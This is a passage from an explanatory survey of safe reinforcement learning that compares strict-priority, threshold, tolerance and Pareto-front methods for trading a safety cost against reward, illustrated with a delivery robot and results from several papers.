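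Stefánsson accepts that some catastrophes, such as human extinction, may have no such borderline cases. He also allows that strict priority may lead to better decisions in practice when nobody can estimate the probabilities and benefits well enough to weigh them. The objection from small risks is therefore strongest when the designers know the risks fairly precisely and a slightly riskier option is far more useful.

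### Meeting a requirement instead of minimising risk

Strict priority also seems to be the wrong way to interpret ordinary requirements. If the managers ask for at most 0.001 entries per trip, Detour meets that limit, and they haven't asked the robot to give up 7 per trip for more safety.

One solution is a threshold beyond which more safety earns nothing. The first comparison then uses

$$\max\big(J_c(\pi),\ d\big)$$

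in place of the cost itself, and the lower value ranks higher. With $d = 0.001$, Slow and Detour tie, and Detour wins on reward. If the managers enlarge the room so that the lowest attainable risk is 0.12, no policy can meet the requirement, but the rule still selects the safest one.

The threshold applies to an average, like a limit in a CMDP, so it violates Independence, and the theorem about deterministic policies no longer applies. With $d = 0.10$ and the original three routes, tossing a coin between Fast and Slow ties with Slow on safety and earns more reward on average. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out another drawback of ignoring small risks: the agent becomes indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. If two routes both earn 9, with risks of 0.001 and 0.000001, the rule may pick either. A third comparison, on the actual risk, would settle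 such ties, but the robot would still never give up any reward for the safer route.

The designers can keep Independence by building the allowance into the definition of an unsafe outcome. For example, they could call a ten-trip shift unsafe only if it contains two or more entries, and let the robot remember whether it has already entered. With the original three routes, strict priority then selects the same policy as a very large penalty on unsafe shifts, which is to take Fast until the first entry and Slow afterwards. This works only if one entry per shift is acceptable.

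Another solution is a tolerance, also called slack in the literature. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) keeps every action whose expected cost is within a small margin of the lowest, then uses the next objective to choose among them. Applied to whole routes, a tolerance of 0.001 selects Detour. Unlike a fixed threshold, a tolerance sets the limit relative to the lowest possible risk. If that risk is 0.12, the limit is 0.121.

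The designers have to measure the tolerance from the safest option and not between pairs. Consider three other routes, again with a tolerance of 0.001:

| Route | Risk | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0.0008 | 5 |
| C | 0.0016 | 9 |

When the robot compares the routes two at a time, it chooses B over A on reward, C over B on reward, and A over C on safety, so its choices form a cycle. If the tolerance is instead measured from the safest route, A, it excludes C and the robot takes B. But if A closes for repairs, B becomes the safest route, C falls within the tolerance, and the robot switches to C, even though it wasn't using A.

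A threshold requires a number for acceptable risk, and a tolerance requires one for acceptable extra risk, but pure strict priority requires neither. Skalse and colleagues see this as the advantage of strict priority, and it means designers don't have to guess a limit that may turn out to be impossible to meet or needlessly lax. *Safety-Polarized and Prioritized Reinforcement Learning* uses pure strict priority, first minimising the probability of an unsafe event and then maximising return among the safest policies. If some policy can reach zero risk, strict priority and a limit of exactly zero select the same policy.

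Shakerinava and colleagues state that strict priority is appropriate only when the objectives can't be traded off, and that such cases may be uncommon. They add that simpler, single-number rewards may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. Designers can test whether their constraint qualifies by asking what risk they would accept on Detour. Strict priority describes their requirement if they would refuse the route at a risk of one in a million and at every smaller nonzero risk. If they would accept some nonzero risk, they are willing to trade safety for reward and need a threshold, a tolerance or a penalty for risk.

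## Training a policy under strict priority

Strict priority compares policies by their expected cost, but an agent in training can only estimate that cost. Skalse and colleagues developed two families of algorithms that work with such estimates. One predicts the cost and reward of each action, then chooses an action. The other changes the policy directly.

### A table for each objective

The first family extends Q-learning, a standard method in which the agent keeps a table of predictions. The entry $Q(s,a)$ is the total that the agent expects if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its best known policy. The lexicographic version has a separate table for each objective, so a task with one constraint needs a cost table $Q_c$ and a reward table $Q_r$. Each step works as follows:

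1. With a small probability, the agent takes a random action so that it keeps exploring.
2. Otherwise, it finds the lowest predicted cost in $Q_c$ and keeps every action whose predicted cost is within the tolerance $\tau$ of it.
3. Among the actions it kept, it takes the one with the highest predicted reward in $Q_r$. If several are within $\tau$ of the highest, it picks one of them at random.
4. It observes the reward, the cost and the next state, and updates both tables.

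If the predictions for the three delivery routes are correct, the choice depends on the tolerance:

| Tolerance | Routes kept | Route taken |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Slow | Slow |
| 0.10 | Slow, Middle | Middle |
| 0.20 | Slow, Middle, Fast | Fast |

The update in step 4 moves the old prediction part of the way towards a new one. For the reward table it is

$$Q_r(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_r(s,a) + \alpha\Big(r + \gamma \max_{a' \in \Delta(s')} Q_r(s',a')\Big)$$

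Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $s'$ is the next state and $\Delta(s')$ is the set of actions that pass the cost comparison there. Ordinary Q-learning takes the maximum over all actions. Suppose the robot rides a lift to the place where the three routes begin. With a tolerance of 0.05 it will take Slow from there, so the lift ride leads to a reward of 2. Without the restriction to $\Delta(s')$, the ride's value in the reward table would be based on the reward of 10 from Fast, a route the robot won't take.

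The tolerance has to be above zero because estimates are rarely exactly equal. Suppose only two routes are open, both with a true risk of 0.10, and the robot's estimates are 0.098 and 0.103. With no tolerance, it would take the first route even if the second earned twice as much reward. With a tolerance of 0.01, the routes count as tied, so the robot takes the one with the higher reward.

### What convergence requires

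Skalse and colleagues prove that this algorithm converges to an optimal policy under strict priority if five conditions hold:

- There are finitely many states and actions.
- Rewards and costs stay within fixed bounds.
- The discount factor is below 1, or every run eventually ends.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace.
- The tolerance is positive but smaller than the difference between any two actions' true values, in every state and for every objective.

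Because of the fourth condition, the robot never completely stops trying Fast during training, though it tries it less and less often, so it keeps entering the forbidden room.

The fifth condition is the hardest to satisfy deliberately. For the three routes, the smallest difference is 0.10 entries, so any tolerance below 0.10 would work. If the robot could also take Detour, which has a risk of 0.001, the tolerance would have to be below 0.001. The designers can't check in advance whether a tolerance is small enough, because the differences depend on the true values, which the agent is trying to learn.

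The condition presumably refers to the smallest nonzero difference in expected cost, since Skalse and colleagues discuss exact ties elsewhere in the paper. Taken literally, it would also exclude those ties, because two actions with the same expected cost make the smallest difference zero, and no positive tolerance is below zero. Without ties, reward would never affect the choice.

One workaround is to start with a large tolerance and shrink it during training. But if it shrinks faster than the estimates settle, the agent may keep discarding one of two equally safe actions. Skalse and colleagues expect a very slow decrease to work in practice but have not proved it. They also suggest setting the tolerance as a percentage of the best predicted value when the scale of the rewards is unknown. This is awkward for a safety cost, because the tolerance will be near zero whenever the safest action's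 predicted cost is near zero.

### How small losses add up

Skalse and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for designers who can't verify the fifth condition. If the other four hold, the agent's expected total for the first objective eventually falls short of the best possible total by at most

$$\frac{\tau}{1-\gamma}$$

plus an error that shrinks to zero. With a tolerance of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, this is $0.01/0.01 = 1$. The permitted loss is 100 times the tolerance, because the tolerance applies to each decision separately.

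Suppose that at every step the robot can either keep to the middle of a corridor, at no risk, or cut a corner, which saves time but adds 0.01 to the expected number of entries. Cutting the corner is always within the tolerance, so the robot does it every time. The total discounted cost is

$$0.01\,(1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \cdots) = 1$$

which is as bad as one certain entry at the start of the run. Skalse and colleagues use a similar example to show that the bound can't be improved.

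To keep the loss to 0.10, the designers would need a tolerance of 0.001, which requires a cost table accurate to about 0.001. Estimating a risk of 0.10 with a typical error of 0.001 takes about 90,000 trips, and the robot would enter the room on about 9,000 of them. A tolerance of 0.01 would require only about 900 trips.

The same bound applies to the second objective, but not to the third or any below it. An action that passes only because of the tolerance could have any value for the third objective. If the designers rank "do not hit people" first, "do not enter the room" second and task reward third, the guarantee doesn't limit how much reward the robot loses.

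### Changing the policy directly

The second family trains a neural network that outputs the policy. In principle, the agent could first reduce its cost until the cost stops falling, and record that level. It could then use a Lagrange multiplier to maximise reward while keeping its cost within the tolerance of that level. The second stage is the same as training with a limit, except that the agent finds the limit itself. The tolerance, which shrinks towards zero during training, also provides the slack that multiplier methods need.

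Running the stages one after the other can be slow, so Skalse and colleagues run them together at different speeds. With two objectives there are four speeds, from fastest to slowest:

1. The critics, which predict future cost and reward.
2. Changes to the policy that reduce cost.
3. Changes to the policy that increase reward.
4. The multiplier.

Each process is so much slower than the one before it that the faster ones have practically finished whenever it takes a step. In the long run, the result is the same as if the agent had completed the stages in order.

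At any moment, though, the agent is following a weighted sum. If $\beta_1$ is the step size for cost, $\beta_2$ the step size for reward and $\lambda$ the multiplier, each update treats one unit of cost as being worth

$$\frac{\beta_1}{\beta_2} + \lambda$$

units of reward. With step sizes of 0.01 and 0.0001 and a multiplier of 40, that is 140. The first term grows without bound as training continues, which is how the method approaches strict priority. But real training stops after a finite number of updates, so it always uses some finite exchange rate. Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar criticism, that methods of this kind trade the priorities off against the task.

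The method has the same convergence guarantee as the algorithm it extends. The version based on A2C, a common policy-gradient algorithm, reaches only a local optimum, meaning that no small change to the policy would improve it. The version based on PPO, another common algorithm, can approach the global optimum, but the proof requires very wide two-layer networks and several other conditions.

### Three tests

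Skalse and colleagues tested three lexicographic agents. One used the value-based method with neural networks in place of tables (LDQN), and the others used A2C and PPO (LA2C and LPPO). They compared them with RCPO and two other constrained methods. The tasks were:

- **CartSafe.** A cart swings a pole, and the agent earns more the higher the pole is. It incurs a cost when the cart leaves a safe region.
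- **GridNav.** The agent crosses a large grid to reach a goal and incurs a cost on unsafe squares. At each step there is a 10% chance that it moves in a random direction.
- **Intersection.** The agent drives a car through dense traffic. It earns 10 for reaching its destination, and each collision costs 1.

| Task | LDQN | LA2C and LPPO | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartSafe | Quite safe, most reward of the safer agents | Quite safe, less reward than RCPO | Quite safe, less reward than LDQN |
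| GridNav | Safest, no reward | Less safe, most reward | About as safe as LA2C and LPPO, low reward |
| Intersection | About as unsafe as random play | About as unsafe as random play, with high reward for LA2C | About as unsafe as random play, high reward |

The lexicographic agents were trained to minimise cost, while the RCPO agents only had to keep it within 10 in CartSafe, 5 in GridNav and 1 in Intersection. An RCPO agent with a cost of 9 in CartSafe therefore met its limit.

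In CartSafe, LDQN sometimes left the safe region, although Skalse and colleagues note that an agent can earn a high reward there without leaving it. In GridNav, LDQN mostly stayed around its starting square. This may be optimal under strict priority, because the random moves probably make crossing the grid riskier than staying put. LA2C and LPPO reached the goal and earned the most reward, but their costs were higher, so they rank below LDQN under strict priority. Someone who prefers their behaviour is willing to accept some extra cost for more reward, which strict priority doesn't allow.

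The results for Intersection are more worrying. No agent learned to avoid collisions, but several learned to reach the destination more often. Skalse and colleagues say their algorithms "fail gracefully" because they go on to optimise the second objective when the first is too difficult.

That is a reasonable description if the first objective is a preference. It would also be correct under strict priority if no policy could reduce collisions, since all policies would then tie on cost. But Skalse and colleagues don't show this. If safer policies exist and the agent failed to find them, the policies don't tie, and the agent is pursuing reward with an unsafe policy. For a hard constraint, this is a failure, and the higher reward may hide it from someone who checks only whether the car arrives.

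Strict priority alone can't prevent this, because it ranks policies but doesn't define which ones are unacceptable. The designers therefore also need a rule for when to reject the trained agent. In Intersection, requiring far fewer collisions than random play would have ruled out every agent.

### Thresholds in a random environment

An agent can also apply a fixed threshold $d$ to each action by replacing the predicted cost $Q_c(s,a)$ with $\max(Q_c(s,a), d)$. With a threshold of 0.10, Middle and Slow tie on cost, and the robot takes Middle because it earns more reward.

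This approach goes back to *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning* by Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998). According to Rietz and colleagues, lexicographic reinforcement learning was originally a way to resolve conflicts like that of Buridan's ass, the hypothetical donkey that starves because it can't choose between two equally good piles of hay. Skalse and colleagues describe the 1998 algorithm as a version of their own algorithm with no tolerance. A threshold reduces the need for a tolerance, because all costs below the threshold count as equal. Peter Vamplew and colleagues later studied the method under the name thresholded lexicographic Q-learning.

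The method can fail when outcomes depend on chance and the designers intend the threshold to apply to the average over whole trips. Suppose every trip begins in a crowded corridor, where passers-by push the robot into the forbidden room with probability 0.05 whatever it does. The robot then chooses between Middle and Slow, and the threshold is 0.10 entries per trip. The predicted number of further entries under Middle is 0.10, which meets the threshold, so the robot takes Middle. The expected total for the whole trip is then 0.15, above the threshold. With Slow, it would have been 0.05.

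Remembering whether it has already entered the room hardly helps the robot. On 95% of trips it hasn't entered it, so it still appears to have its full allowance of 0.10 and takes Middle. Even if it takes Slow on the other 5%, the average is 0.145.

The method can also be too cautious. In the earlier example with two depots, a limit on the average let the robot take Fast on every trip from the first depot. But the predicted cost of Fast from there is 0.20, so with a threshold of 0.10 the robot takes Middle and gives up half the reward.

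Minimising cost without a threshold avoids both problems, because the policy with the lowest expected cost overall also has the lowest expected cost from each point onwards. With a threshold, whether an action is acceptable depends on the risks taken earlier in the trip and on other trips, which the predicted cost doesn't include.

In 2024, Tercan and Prabhu proposed a policy-gradient method called the lexicographic projection algorithm. According to *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the algorithm finds the most important objective that the policy doesn't yet satisfy and improves it while preserving the more important ones. It follows that objective's gradient, the direction of change that improves the objective fastest, unless doing so would harm a more important objective. In that case, it projects the gradient onto a cone of directions around the more important objective's gradient.

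This kind of gradient describes the effect on the whole policy, so it can account for the crowded corridor. The robot's total risk of 0.15 exceeds 0.10, so the first step is to reduce it, which the robot can do by taking Slow more often. Taking Slow on half of its trips brings the total to exactly 0.10.

### Blocking actions outright

The value-based algorithm of Skalse and colleagues compares actions one by one. This works for choosing among three routes but not for choosing a steering angle, which can take infinitely many values. Rietz and colleagues designed prioritised soft Q-decomposition (PSQD) for tasks with continuous actions like this.

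PSQD first learns the more important objective on its own. When it learns the next one, it blocks every action that is worse than the best by more than a tolerance. The combined prediction is

$$Q(s,a) = \ln c(s,a) + Q_r(s,a)$$

where $c$ is 1 for a permitted action and 0 for a blocked one. Since $\ln 1 = 0$, a permitted action keeps its predicted reward. A blocked action gets a value of minus infinity, which is the limit of $\ln x$ as $x$ approaches 0.

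The agent then takes each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. With a tolerance of 0.10, the delivery robot would take Middle on about 95% of trips and Slow on 5%, and it would never take Fast. To find permitted actions in a continuous range, the agent samples from the policies it has already learned and discards any blocked actions.

Rietz and colleagues describe this as turning a strict-priority problem into one with a single reward. This is consistent with the earlier result that no single score can rank every combination of risk and reward, because the new reward assigns minus infinity to every blocked action and so doesn't rank the blocked actions against each other. The designers also can't write down the new reward until the agent has learned the first objective.

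In one test, an agent had to reach the top of a flat area without hitting an obstacle shaped like an upside-down U. Rietz and colleagues first combined two policies, each trained separately on one objective. The combined policy never hit the obstacle, but it sometimes got stuck inside the U. After further training on the second objective, reaching the top, with the blocked actions removed, it learned to drive out and around. It could learn this using only data stored from earlier training.

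PSQD was the only method compared that had no collisions while it learned to reach the goal. Another method used the same test for unacceptable actions but subtracted 100 from the reward instead of blocking them, and it violated the priorities. Some of the others reached the goal faster by driving through the obstacle. PSQD also worked on a simulated robot arm with nine controls. The arm moved around a forbidden region, while an agent maximising the sum of the two objectives passed through it.

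However, the agent avoids collisions only after it has learned about the obstacle. While it is still learning the first objective, nothing blocks its actions, so it may collide many times.

The tolerance also needs careful tuning. Rietz and colleagues tried eight values in the obstacle task, where each step inside the obstacle costs at least 10 and being close to it costs up to 1:

| Tolerance | Result |
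|---|---|
| 0, 0.1 and 0.25 | Avoided the obstacle but made no progress on reaching the goal |
| 0.63 and 1.58 | Avoided the obstacle and made considerable progress |
| 3.98, 10 and 100 | Reached the goal by moving through the obstacle |

Rietz and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the tolerance by hand is a limitation, because the right tolerance depends on the scale of the predicted values. They suggest looking at these values in a few important states and setting a tolerance that excludes the unwanted actions there. This method may miss losses that build up over many steps, since each action can be within the tolerance even if the whole route isn't.

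### Learning from stored data

An agent that learns from stored data takes no actions during training, so it can't find out what happens when it tries something new. LexiSafe trains a single policy on such data in two phases:

1. The policy learns to imitate recorded actions, giving more weight to those with lower predicted cost.
2. The same policy gives more weight to actions with higher predicted reward, while a multiplier penalises predicted cost.

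In both phases, the policy has to stay close to the behaviour in the data. For example, suppose the data contain equal numbers of trips on Fast, Middle and Slow, so the average risk is 0.10. The first phase multiplies the weight of each trip by

$$e^{-\beta(\text{cost} - \text{average cost})}$$

With $\beta = 10$, the weights are 0.37 for Fast, 1 for Middle and 2.72 for Slow. The policy would learn to take Fast on 9% of trips, Middle on 24% and Slow on 67%.

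Although LexiSafe is named after lexicographic order, its second phase maximises reward among all policies whose cost is within a limit, not just those with the lowest cost. With a limit of 0.10 entries per trip, the target is therefore a policy like Middle or the coin toss between Fast and Slow, as in a CMDP. The first phase minimises cost to move the policy towards safe behaviour, and the multiplier preserves that behaviour while the policy is trained on reward.

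The multiplier should depend on the new policy's cost. For the version with one constraint, Yang and colleagues suggest estimating that cost from a random batch of the stored data. But the batch records the costs of whoever collected the data. If the collector averaged 0.15 entries per trip, the estimate could stay above a limit of 0.10 even after the new policy had stopped entering the room, and the multiplier would keep rising unnecessarily. The version for several ranked constraints partly addresses this by combining recorded costs with predicted ones.

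Yang and colleagues report that LexiSafe had fewer safety violations and better task performance than other constrained methods that learn from stored data. They also prove a bound on how far the policy from the first phase can exceed the limit. If $N$ is the number of recorded steps, the bound is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt{N}}$$

Halving the possible excess therefore takes four times as much data. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the bound 100 times larger, so the agent would need 10,000 times as much data to compensate. The bound also grows with the size of the network, and each additional ranked constraint increases the data required.

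The proof assumes that the data cover everything the new policy might do. If nobody ever drove the robot through a certain corridor, the guarantee doesn't apply to a policy that goes through that corridor. Data from a very careful operator may also be a poor basis for learning, because they contain few examples of what leads to an entry.

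## Learning a set of trade-offs and choosing one

The methods described so far settle the balance between cost and reward during training, through a limit, a priority or a tolerance. A designer can also train a range of policies, from cautious to risky, and apply the limit only when someone selects one. For the delivery robot, the Pareto front consists of Fast, Middle and Slow. If the managers allow at most 0.10 entries per trip, they select Middle. If they later lower the limit to 0.05, they switch to Slow without retraining.

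Learning a set of trade-offs and choosing one helps when nobody can name a sensible limit beforehand. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot's motors. It is hard to predict how much effort a task will take, so any limit on effort is a guess.

### From populations of designs to sets of policies

The idea owes much to evolutionary optimisation, in which a program repeatedly makes altered copies of a population of candidate designs, compares them and keeps the better ones. With several objectives, it can keep every design that no other design dominates. Researchers in this field also turned constraints into objectives by minimising the amount of violation. A good design that slightly breaks a constraint can then stay in the population, and later altered copies of it may satisfy the constraint. The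 search by Audet and colleagues compares designs that violate the constraints in much the same way.

With policies in place of designs, the resulting set depends on how the program builds it:

- **Weighted sums.** Training with a penalty of 20 gives Fast, and training with a penalty of 60 gives Slow. No penalty gives Middle, because it lies below the convex envelope.
- **Limits.** If the robot must keep to one route, training with limits of 0, 0.10 and 0.20 gives Slow, Middle and Fast.
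- **Dominance.** A program that compares the routes directly keeps all three.

If the robot may choose its route at random, the front consists instead of all the mixtures of Fast and Slow.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues also build a front by repeated training, but without weights on the rewards. Their program works out an improved policy for each objective separately, and the designer limits how far each one may move from the current policy. The program then fits a single new policy to all the improved ones. An objective with a looser limit has more influence. Multiplying an objective's reward by 10 changes nothing. The limits control only how much influence each objective has, so they don't cap the number of times the robot enters the room.

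### How C-MORL fills in a front

Training once for every possible limit becomes expensive with many objectives. If there are nine, and the designers try ten limits on each of eight while maximising the ninth, they have 100 million problems to solve. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this with an algorithm called C-MORL, which trains a few policies and then fills the gaps between them:

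1. The program trains several policies in parallel, each with its own fixed weights on the objectives.
2. It selects the policies on the front with the most empty space around them. From each one, it improves one objective at a time, while every other objective must keep at least a fraction $\beta$ of its value from the previous step.
3. When a user states a set of weights, the program returns the stored policy with the highest weighted sum.

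To measure the empty space in step 2, Liu and colleagues use the crowding distance from an evolutionary algorithm by Kalyanmoy Deb and colleagues. For each objective, the program takes the difference between the policy's two neighbours and divides it by the full range of that objective. It then adds up the results. Suppose the delivery robot has learned five mixtures of Fast and Slow:

| Share of trips on Fast | Risk | Reward | Crowding distance |
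|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 2 | end of the front |
| 10% | 0.02 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 8.4 | 1.6 |
| 100% | 0.20 | 10 | end of the front |

Of the three policies in the middle, those at 20% and 80% have the largest distances, so the program extends the front from them and fills the gap between them.

The floors in step 2 change at each step, so unlike fixed safety limits, they restrict only how much the robot gives up in one step. They also work only for positive quantities, since 90% of −0.20 is −0.18, which is stricter than the current value. So suppose the designers count the share of clean trips instead of entries, and set $\beta$ to 0.9. Starting from Slow, where every trip is clean, the first floor is 0.90. If the robot must keep to one route, the best policy above this floor is Middle, which no weighted sum can find. If it may mix routes, it takes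 Fast on half its trips. The next floor is then 0.81, which allows Fast on 95% of trips, and the one after that is about 0.73, which allows Fast on every trip.

Step 3 has the same drawback as weighted sums. Even if the set contains Middle, no weights will select it while Fast and Slow are also there. A designer who wants to apply a limit has to replace this step with a different rule, such as choosing the stored policy with the highest reward among those with at most 0.10 entries per trip.

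Liu and colleagues compare fronts mainly by hypervolume. This is the area (or volume, with more than two objectives) of all outcomes that are no worse than a fixed reference point and that at least one policy in the set matches or beats. For the three routes, with a reference point of reward 0 and risk 0.25, Slow covers an area of $2 \times 0.25 = 0.50$, Middle adds $3 \times 0.15 = 0.45$ and Fast adds $5 \times 0.05 = 0.25$, for a total of 1.20. Without Middle, the total would be 0.90.

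C-MORL had the highest average hypervolume on all ten benchmarks. These are some of the results, in units that differ from task to task:

| Task | Objectives | Best rival | C-MORL | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 2 | 1.26 | 1.39 | 10% |
| Hopper | 3 | 1.94 | 2.29 | 18% |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | 2 | 3.10 | 3.13 | 1% |
| Building heating | 3 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 15% |
| Building heating | 9 | 7.28 | 7.93 | 9% |

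Liu and colleagues claim that C-MORL achieves a hypervolume up to 35% larger than that of the best existing methods. Their tables show a lead of that size on Hopper with three objectives, but only over one of the weaker methods. The largest lead over the best competing method on any task is 18%, and the difference on Ant is well within the variation between runs. C-MORL's speed advantage is clearer. On the task with nine objectives, three of the five competing methods had not finished after 100 hours.

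None of these tasks had a safety limit, and hypervolume is a doubtful measure for tasks that do. If the reward from Fast doubled to 20, the hypervolume of the three routes would rise from 1.20 to 1.70, but nobody could use the improvement under a limit of 0.10.

### Training the selector

Choosing the trade-off can also be part of the training. *Learning Feasible Scalarizations in Constrained Markov Decision Processes Using a Stochastic Meta-Policy*, a workshop paper by Al Ozaibi, Toquebiau and colleagues (2026), uses one policy to control the agent and another, the meta-policy, to set the weights on its objectives. The agent is a simulated point that travels back and forth along a corridor with moving obstacles in the middle. Every five steps, the meta-policy chooses new weights for reaching goals, making progress, saving energy and avoiding collisions.

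Al Ozaibi and colleagues change the weights during a run because a fixed weighting has to be safe everywhere. A weighting that works well in open space might cause collisions near obstacles, and a designer would have to discard it. But switching between safe policies can be unsafe. Suppose one policy drives the delivery robot quickly through an empty hall, and another drives it slowly through a crowded corridor. Both may meet the limit, but a robot that switches from the second to the first halfway along the corridor will drive quickly through the crowd.

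The meta-policy therefore has its own limit of two collisions per episode, which a PID-controlled multiplier enforces. It also receives a bonus for varying the weights it chooses, so it should narrow its choice only where some weights would cause collisions.

The limit applied only in the last of three training stages. Before that, collisions often spiked above two per episode. Once it applied, collisions settled below the limit and the agent reached fewer goals. In the examples Al Ozaibi and colleagues show, the meta-policy gave more weight to avoiding collisions near an obstacle and varied its weights more after passing it.

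The study covers one environment and three training runs, with no comparison against other methods, so it doesn't show that a meta-policy is better than an ordinary CMDP agent. The managers also get no front to inspect, because a trained network chooses for them.

### Several rewards under one limit

A front can also be useful after the managers set the limit. For example, they might allow 0.10 entries per trip but not have decided how to balance delivery speed against battery life. The robot then has two task rewards and one cost.

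Training on two rewards at once can fail because of conflicting gradients. Suppose the policy has only two adjustable numbers. Raising the first by one unit increases speed by 4 and reduces battery life by 1, while raising the second increases both by 1. The gradients are

$$g_{\text{speed}} = (4, 1) \qquad g_{\text{battery}} = (-1, 1)$$

The gradients for speed, $(4, 1)$, and battery life, $(-1, 1)$, sum to $(3, 2)$. A step in that direction changes speed by $4 \times 3 + 1 \times 2 = 14$ and battery life by $-1 \times 3 + 1 \times 2 = -1$. Battery life gets worse because the larger speed gradient dominates the sum, although raising only the second number would have improved both.

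CR-MOPO, the algorithm that Gu and colleagues propose, looks for a direction that makes the smallest of the weighted improvements as large as possible. It also keeps the direction close to the weighted average of the gradients and limits how much the policy changes. Each round has three steps:

1. The program estimates the policy's expected total for every reward and every cost.
2. If every cost is within its limit plus a small tolerance, the program updates the policy to improve the rewards.
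3. If not, it picks one cost that is too high and updates the policy to reduce that cost, without regard to the rewards.

If the policy violates the constraint, the third step lowers the cost before pursuing more reward, so the cost needs no weight. For example, a delivery robot that takes Fast on 55% of its trips has a risk of 0.11. If the limit is 0.10 and the tolerance is negligible, the program makes the robot take Fast less often. Once the share falls to 45%, the risk is 0.09 and the program goes back to improving the rewards, so the risk hovers around the limit.

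After training, the program randomly picks one of the policies that passed the check in step 2. Gu and colleagues prove that, in small problems with finitely many states and actions, the chosen policy's expected cost exceeds the limit by at most an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. Another version of the algorithm also treats the cost as an objective in step 2, which tends to keep the policy's cost further below the limit.

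*Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2024) turns the rewards into constraints as well. Its algorithm, CoMOGA, looks for the smallest change to the policy that improves every reward by a required amount and keeps every cost within its limit. The required amount is larger for rewards with a higher preference. With equal preferences, the direction in the example above is about $(1, 3.6)$, which raises speed by 7.6 and battery life by 2.6.

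CoMOGA estimates these effects with straight-line approximations, so an update can still break a limit. If that happens, the next update ignores the rewards and makes the smallest change that should bring all the costs back within their limits. CR-MOPO reduces only one excessive cost at a time, and it ignores the costs while improving the rewards. CoMOGA also trains a single network that takes the preferences as an input, so the managers can change the balance between speed and battery life without retraining.

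Both papers compare their algorithm with LP3, the earlier method that learns a preference between objectives. These are approximate rewards for CR-MOPO and LP3 on two simulated robots, with a cost limit of 1.5:

| Robot and reward | LP3 | CR-MOPO |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, moving | just over 250 | over 800 |
| Walker, height | about 800 | over 600 |
| Humanoid, moving left | about 400 | at least 400 |
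| Humanoid, moving forward | about 300 | about 600 |

Gu and colleagues call their results significantly better. The figures support this on Humanoid, but on Walker neither method dominates, because LP3 earned more reward for height. Gu and colleagues suggest that CR-MOPO may earn more reward partly because it takes policies up to the constraint limit, and they recommend a stricter limit for anyone who wants a safety margin. CR-MOPO ignored its constraints for the first 40 epochs of training, or the first five on this Humanoid task, so the results provide little evidence about safety while the agent is learning.

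Kim and colleagues tested CoMOGA on a two-legged and a four-legged walking robot that had to keep balance, body height and foot timing within limits. CoMOGA met all the limits on both robots and had the highest hypervolume. LP3 did about as well on the four-legged robot but worse on the two-legged one. CoMOGA also had the highest hypervolume in all four Safety Gymnasium tasks, where robots move to goals and avoid obstacles, while LP3 broke a limit in at least one of them. The graphs for the walking robots shade only a quarter of a standard deviation over five runs, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

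Another test supports handling the limits inside the update. Kim and colleagues combined a different method of avoiding gradient conflicts with ordinary Lagrange multipliers. The combination broke one limit on the four-legged robot. It met every limit on the two-legged robot, but its hypervolume was much lower than CoMOGA's.

CoMOGA is designed to prevent any reward from getting worse, but moving from one policy on a front to another always worsens at least one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the trained policies may therefore cover only a narrow part of the front.

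### Deleting unsafe policies from a front

Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that, with several rewards, learning the Pareto front without any constraint and then deleting the policies that break the limit doesn't generally give the safe Pareto front. The safe Pareto front consists of the safe policies that no other safe policy dominates when policies are compared by their rewards alone.

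To see the problem, give each delivery route a second reward for battery life:

| Route | Delivery reward | Battery reward | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 6 | 0.20 |
| Middle | 5 | 4 | 0.10 |
| Slow | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Fast has the highest value for both rewards, so it dominates the other two routes and is the only one on the unconstrained front. It doesn't meet a limit of 0.10, so the designers would have to delete it, which would leave that front empty. Middle and Slow both meet the limit and neither dominates the other, so the safe front contains both.

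The deletion method still fails when policies can randomise between routes. Fast dominates every mixture of the routes, so deleting Fast leaves nothing. The best safe policy is the coin toss between Fast and Slow, which earns 6 for deliveries and 5.5 for battery life, more than either Middle or Slow on both objectives.

Making risk an axis of the front solves this problem. Because Fast is riskier than the other two routes, it no longer dominates them, and all three are on the front. Deleting Fast then correctly leaves Middle and Slow.

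This works in general. Suppose policy A is on the safe front, and another policy B dominates it when cost counts as an axis. B's cost can't be higher than A's, so B is also safe. B can't be higher on any reward either, or A would not be on the safe front. B must therefore have the same rewards as A at a lower cost, and the designers lose nothing by replacing A with B.

But the deletion can leave too many policies. In the original example, with only the delivery reward, deleting Fast leaves Middle and Slow, even though Slow is not on the safe front as Li and colleagues define it, because Middle earns more and also meets the limit. The designers can remove policies like Slow by comparing the remaining policies again on rewards alone, or keep them in case the managers later want a stricter limit.

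All this assumes a complete front. In that example, a set built from weighted sums contains only Fast and Slow, so a limit of 0.10 leaves only Slow. Gaps in the set have a similar effect. If the mixtures nearest the limit have risks of 0.08 and 0.12, the robot has to use the first and earns 5.2, although it could earn 6 within the limit.

### Zero violation during training

Li and colleagues also propose an algorithm that keeps every policy the agent uses within the limit during training, with high probability. To choose among safe policies, the designers give each reward a weight $\lambda_i$, and the algorithm minimises

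$$\mu \log \sum_i \exp\left(\frac{\lambda_i\,(V_i^* + \iota - V_i(\pi))}{\mu}\right)$$
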